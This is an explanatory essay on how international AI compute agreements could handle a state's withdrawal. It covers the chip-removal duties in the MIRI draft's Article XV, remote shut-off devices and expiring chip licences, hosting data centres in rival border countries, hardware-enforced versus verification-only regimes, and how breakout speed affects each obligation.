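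A state that gives up its stockpile but keeps the means of production can build a new one, as Iran did. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia but stored most of its surplus centrifuges at home under IAEA seal. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran built up a new stockpile, much of it far closer to bomb grade than anything it had shipped out.

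### What Article XV of the MIRI draft requires

Article XV requires a departing state, during its 12 months' notice, to help the other parties certify that it will be unable to train, modify or run AI systems above the agreement's limits. Under their supervision, the state must either send every cluster larger than 16 H100s abroad, to a place under control that the Executive Council has approved, or make it permanently inoperable. It must do the same with other assets that could help it build superintelligence, such as equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond anything they readily found in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties.

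Because the duties fall due while the state is still a party, refusing to perform them is an ordinary breach, and the state remains responsible for that breach after it leaves.

A state that left this way could run less AI than one that stayed. Members can run permitted models in large monitored data centres, but a former member would have only small, scattered groups of chips. At the 2025 price MIRI uses, a state with 100,000 H100s would give up about $3 billion of equipment. A country with a chip industry would lose far more. South Korea, for example, might have to surrender the most advanced factories of Samsung and SK Hynix.

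A government that had decided to build a prohibited system would therefore have no reason of its own to comply. Scher and colleagues recognise this difficulty and cite North Korea, which sanctions did not stop. They rely on the threat of protective actions, which the draft still allows against a state that has left. MIRI presents orderly withdrawal as one of several ways to avoid military conflict.

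That threat might persuade a small state, but it would be much less credible against the United States or China. Even a small state might doubt that surrendering its chips would make it safe. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and other states, and Russia later invaded.

Some states might comply anyway. A government that did not want superintelligence could still leave because it objected to foreign inspectors or to the cost. It might accept losing its large clusters to avoid suspicion, especially if other countries agreed to keep selling it AI services, which the draft does not guarantee.

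If a government does want a prohibited system, Article XV is more useful as a test of its intentions. A state that refused to hand over its first chips a month after giving notice would reveal those intentions with 11 months of the notice period left. But the article sets no deadlines within the 12 months, so a state could keep promising to deliver everything at the end.

Equal monthly deliveries would not solve this. A state with a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, in about three days. Giving up half the chips would add only three days. After 11 equal monthly deliveries, the state would still have about 83,000 chips, enough to finish the run in five weeks. A useful schedule would have to take well over nine-tenths of the chips out of service near the start. Inspectors could disconnect and seal them first and ship them later,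 but the state could break the seals, as North Korea did.

### Shut-off devices, lapsing licences and foreign sites

Scher and colleagues list three stronger arrangements that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install devices in each other's large clusters that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. They could make new chips that run only while several countries keep approving them. Or they could put important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them if a party left.

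Someone has to decide to use a shut-off device, and leaders might hesitate to destroy property worth billions and invite the same in return. Licensed chips stop working unless someone renews the licence. This removes an advantage North Korea had in the Security Council, where inaction favoured the departing state.

The length of the licence limits how much computing a state could do after leaving. A government planning to leave would do so just after a renewal, to get the most use out of its chips. With a three-month licence, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before they locked. A one-week licence would allow 2.4 × 10²⁵ and a one-day licence 3.5 × 10²⁴, which is still above the MIRI draft's ceiling. Shorter licences reduce the risk of breakout, but even when no state is trying to leave, a failed connection or a diplomatic quarrel could stop a country's data centres within days.

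Deciding who must approve a renewal is also hard. If the United States and China are the only approvers and one signature is enough, a departing state can renew its own licence. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's chips by refusing. A third approver would allow a rule of two out of three. The departing state would then need one ally to keep its chips running, but the other two could refuse renewal together even if it had done nothing wrong.

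Plan A would have the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China build its own in Canada, on the American border. The plan relies on these foreign sites being vulnerable. The AI Futures Project calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes shut-off devices controlled by the rival country as an alternative or an addition.

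The United States could not defend a data centre in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the chips before Chinese forces arrived. China could do the same with a data centre in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side would therefore lose its new chips without either having to bomb the other's territory. Plan A warns that more distant sites might tempt the owner to fight for its data centres, or make destroying them so difficult that neither side bothered.

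Both countries would then fall back on reserve stocks of chips that they had agreed on when they made the deal. The reserves would be smaller than the stocks they replaced, and their relative sizes would reflect the balance of power before the deal. They could include specialised chips that run only particular, safer models.

The arrangement is meant to undo the growth in compute that makes a late breakout faster. In Gan's example, each country has 16 times as many chips after two years, so destroying everything built since the start would eliminate 94% of them. The time the follower needs to catch up would return from 5.7 months to about 12, and smaller reserves would lengthen it further. The parties would still have to find any hidden chips, which would matter much more once the rest were gone.

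Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though both are sovereign states with their own interests. They would want something in return for hosting sites that are obvious targets, and either could change its mind. Mongolia also presents large practical problems. Ten million H100s would need about 14 gigawatts, several times what all of the country's power stations can produce, and everything reaching the site by land would have to cross Russia or China.

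Friedman also doubts that vulnerability necessarily brings stability. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to seize its data centres, and destroy them over a misunderstanding. Because this would be much less terrible than a nuclear exchange, leaders might be quicker to do it.

### Chips that enforce rules and chips that only report

Hardware could also enforce an agreement's limits directly. In *Part III*, the last of three reports for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a proposed technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, inside a protective enclosure. This processor could confirm what the chip had done or limit what it could do.

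They compare two kinds of agreement. In the first, the hardware only lets a state prove to others that it is keeping the rules. If it stops, the others respond by other means, probably by abandoning the rules themselves. In the second, the hardware enforces the rules. A chip might be built not to take part in a training run above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks, and no government could change the rules by itself.

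Enforcement built into the chips would probably work better after an exit, because the chips would still have the same restrictions once the government had left the agreement. A state with its own chip industry could gradually escape those restrictions by making chips without the extra processor, but the other states would have time to react.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, because a state could prepare in secret to break an agreement that locks chips. It could spend years finding a way to unlock its own chips. When it did, its rival's chips would still be locked, and the rival might need a long time to unlock them. Under a verification agreement no chips are locked, so the rival could begin racing as soon as it learned of the breach.

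They illustrate this with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the state that defects first wins with probability q when there is no catastrophe, then:

value of defecting = 1.5 × 0.9 × q = 1.35q

Defecting is better than keeping the agreement when q is above about 74%. If the rival responds at once, q stays near 50% and defecting is worth only 0.68. If secret preparation raised q to 80%, defecting would be worth 1.08, slightly more than keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, defecting is better once q passes 56%, which even a verification agreement might not prevent.

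They make an exception for a breach that could be decisive within hours, which they did not consider particularly plausible in 2025. In that case, a rival would gain little from being free to respond, so locked chips would be safer. Another weakness of verification is that an agreement leaving every chip unlocked could collapse into a sudden and very dangerous race.

An open exit creates another enforcement problem. In the simplest version that Aarne and Petrie describe, every approving state must sign each change to the rules. If China left, it could refuse to sign the change that would free American chips, and the United States would still be bound by the agreement. The United States then could not carry out a threat to resume development, which may be the strongest deterrent between the two powers. Drafters could avoid this by approving in advance a release that takes effect for the remaining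 parties when one of them leaves.

This applies only to chips made with the extra processor. The world already has tens of millions of H100-equivalents without it, and those could train a prohibited model even if the newer chips worked as intended. The parties would have to retire the old chips or keep them under inspection.

### What a state cannot hand back

A departing state that shipped every chip abroad would still have its model weights, its algorithms and its engineers' skills. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative wanted scientific and technological information, as well as equipment, to remain under safeguards after a state left the NPT. It is difficult to see how safeguards could cover information, because inspectors can't seal what an engineer remembers the way they can seal a canister of plutonium.

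Nuclear knowledge has the same problem. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a nuclear smuggling network. According to a 2008 IAEA report quoted by Goldschmidt, much of the network's sensitive information, including information about weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easy to pass on. But even a country with a perfect copy of a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and getting it has usually been the harder part.

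A file of model weights is closer to a finished weapon than a bomb design is, because its owner can use it without manufacturing anything, although the owner does need chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, but engineers often compress weights to half that size. The compressed model would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the 16 H100s that a former member could keep together. The state could run it for a small number of users, but could not run thousands of copies in parallel to do research. Removing chips therefore limits how much a state can do with its weights, even if nobody can find every copy of the file.

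Weights may also keep their value longer during a pause. Models soon fall behind in a race, but if everyone has stopped at the same level, the departing state's copy will still be among the best years later. The MIRI draft limits this danger by banning new models above its ceiling, though models trained before the agreement would still exist. Plan A permits stronger models and relies on tight security for their weights.

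Algorithms are harder to contain than weights because so many people already understand them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The critical group is small enough to monitor, and the draft provides for tracking the employment of people who have done restricted research. A precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. But the monitoring would end when the researchers' country left the agreement, and its government could recall them to a secret project the next day. Offering them jobs abroad before the country leaves might slow that project more than any clause about information.

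### Why the great powers might refuse

The government that controls a shut-off device could use it for purposes unrelated to AI safety, such as threatening a shutdown during a trade dispute or a war over Taiwan. If one power's economy depended less on AI than the other's, that power might even gain from a mutual shutdown. A critic made this argument in a debate with the AI Futures Project and added that China might not trust an unstable American president with the switch. The critic also pointed out that early-warning systems can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree for months about whether a training run was dangerous.

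The same critic thought Plan A needed rules for settling disputes before anyone used the switch. A member of the project replied that even an agreement without such rules would be better than the present race, and invited better proposals. That answer is reasonable if the race would probably end in catastrophe. But a government that considers catastrophe unlikely would be giving a rival power over much of its economy, a definite danger, to avoid an uncertain one.

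Governments are already suspicious of such devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches. Unlike a sales contract, a treaty would give China equal control over American chips, but American officials might find that even harder to accept.

Shutting down chips would also interrupt both military and lawful uses of AI, such as reading hospital scans. Aarne and Petrie suggest that locked chips could always permit small computations and the use of models already approved as safe, so hospitals could keep using AI while large training runs stopped. They think these exceptions would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, so the first shut-off devices would probably stop all computation.

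These drawbacks make hardware restrictions most likely where they are least necessary. A small country that imports all its chips might accept an expiring licence as a condition of buying them, but other countries could also restrain it by withholding new chips. Sanctions would hardly affect the United States and China, which also have the power to reject chips that can be switched off from abroad.

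### How breakout speed changes the value of each obligation

Promises take time to enforce. If sanctions need a year to change a government's mind, they might stop a breakout that takes 45 months, but not one that takes a month. When breakout is fast, promises therefore do almost nothing to stop the first dangerous system, although they could still justify penalties afterwards.

Removal forces a state to spend time replacing what it gave up, and that delay matters more when breakout is faster. If rebuilding a stock of chips took two years, removal would lengthen a 45-month breakout by about half, to 69 months. A one-month breakout would take 25 months, and nearly all the time other governments had to respond would come from the removal. Secret preparation could shorten the delay only if the state had hidden chips or the means to make them.

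Hardware restrictions can add a similar delay, but nobody outside the departing state would know how long they would last. Restrictions that held for two years would be as useful as removing the chips. If the state had already learned to defeat them, they would add no delay and might hold back only its rivals. A slow breakout would give those rivals time to lift the restrictions on their own chips, but a fast one might be over before they had done so.

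The speed of breakout also affects when chips have to be removed. Under Article XV, a state would have to give up its chips after announcing that it is leaving, when a government able to break out in a month has the strongest reason to keep them. Foreign sites and limits on total stocks would already be in place by then, so the departing government would not have to give up anything further. It would, however, have had to accept those limits when it joined.
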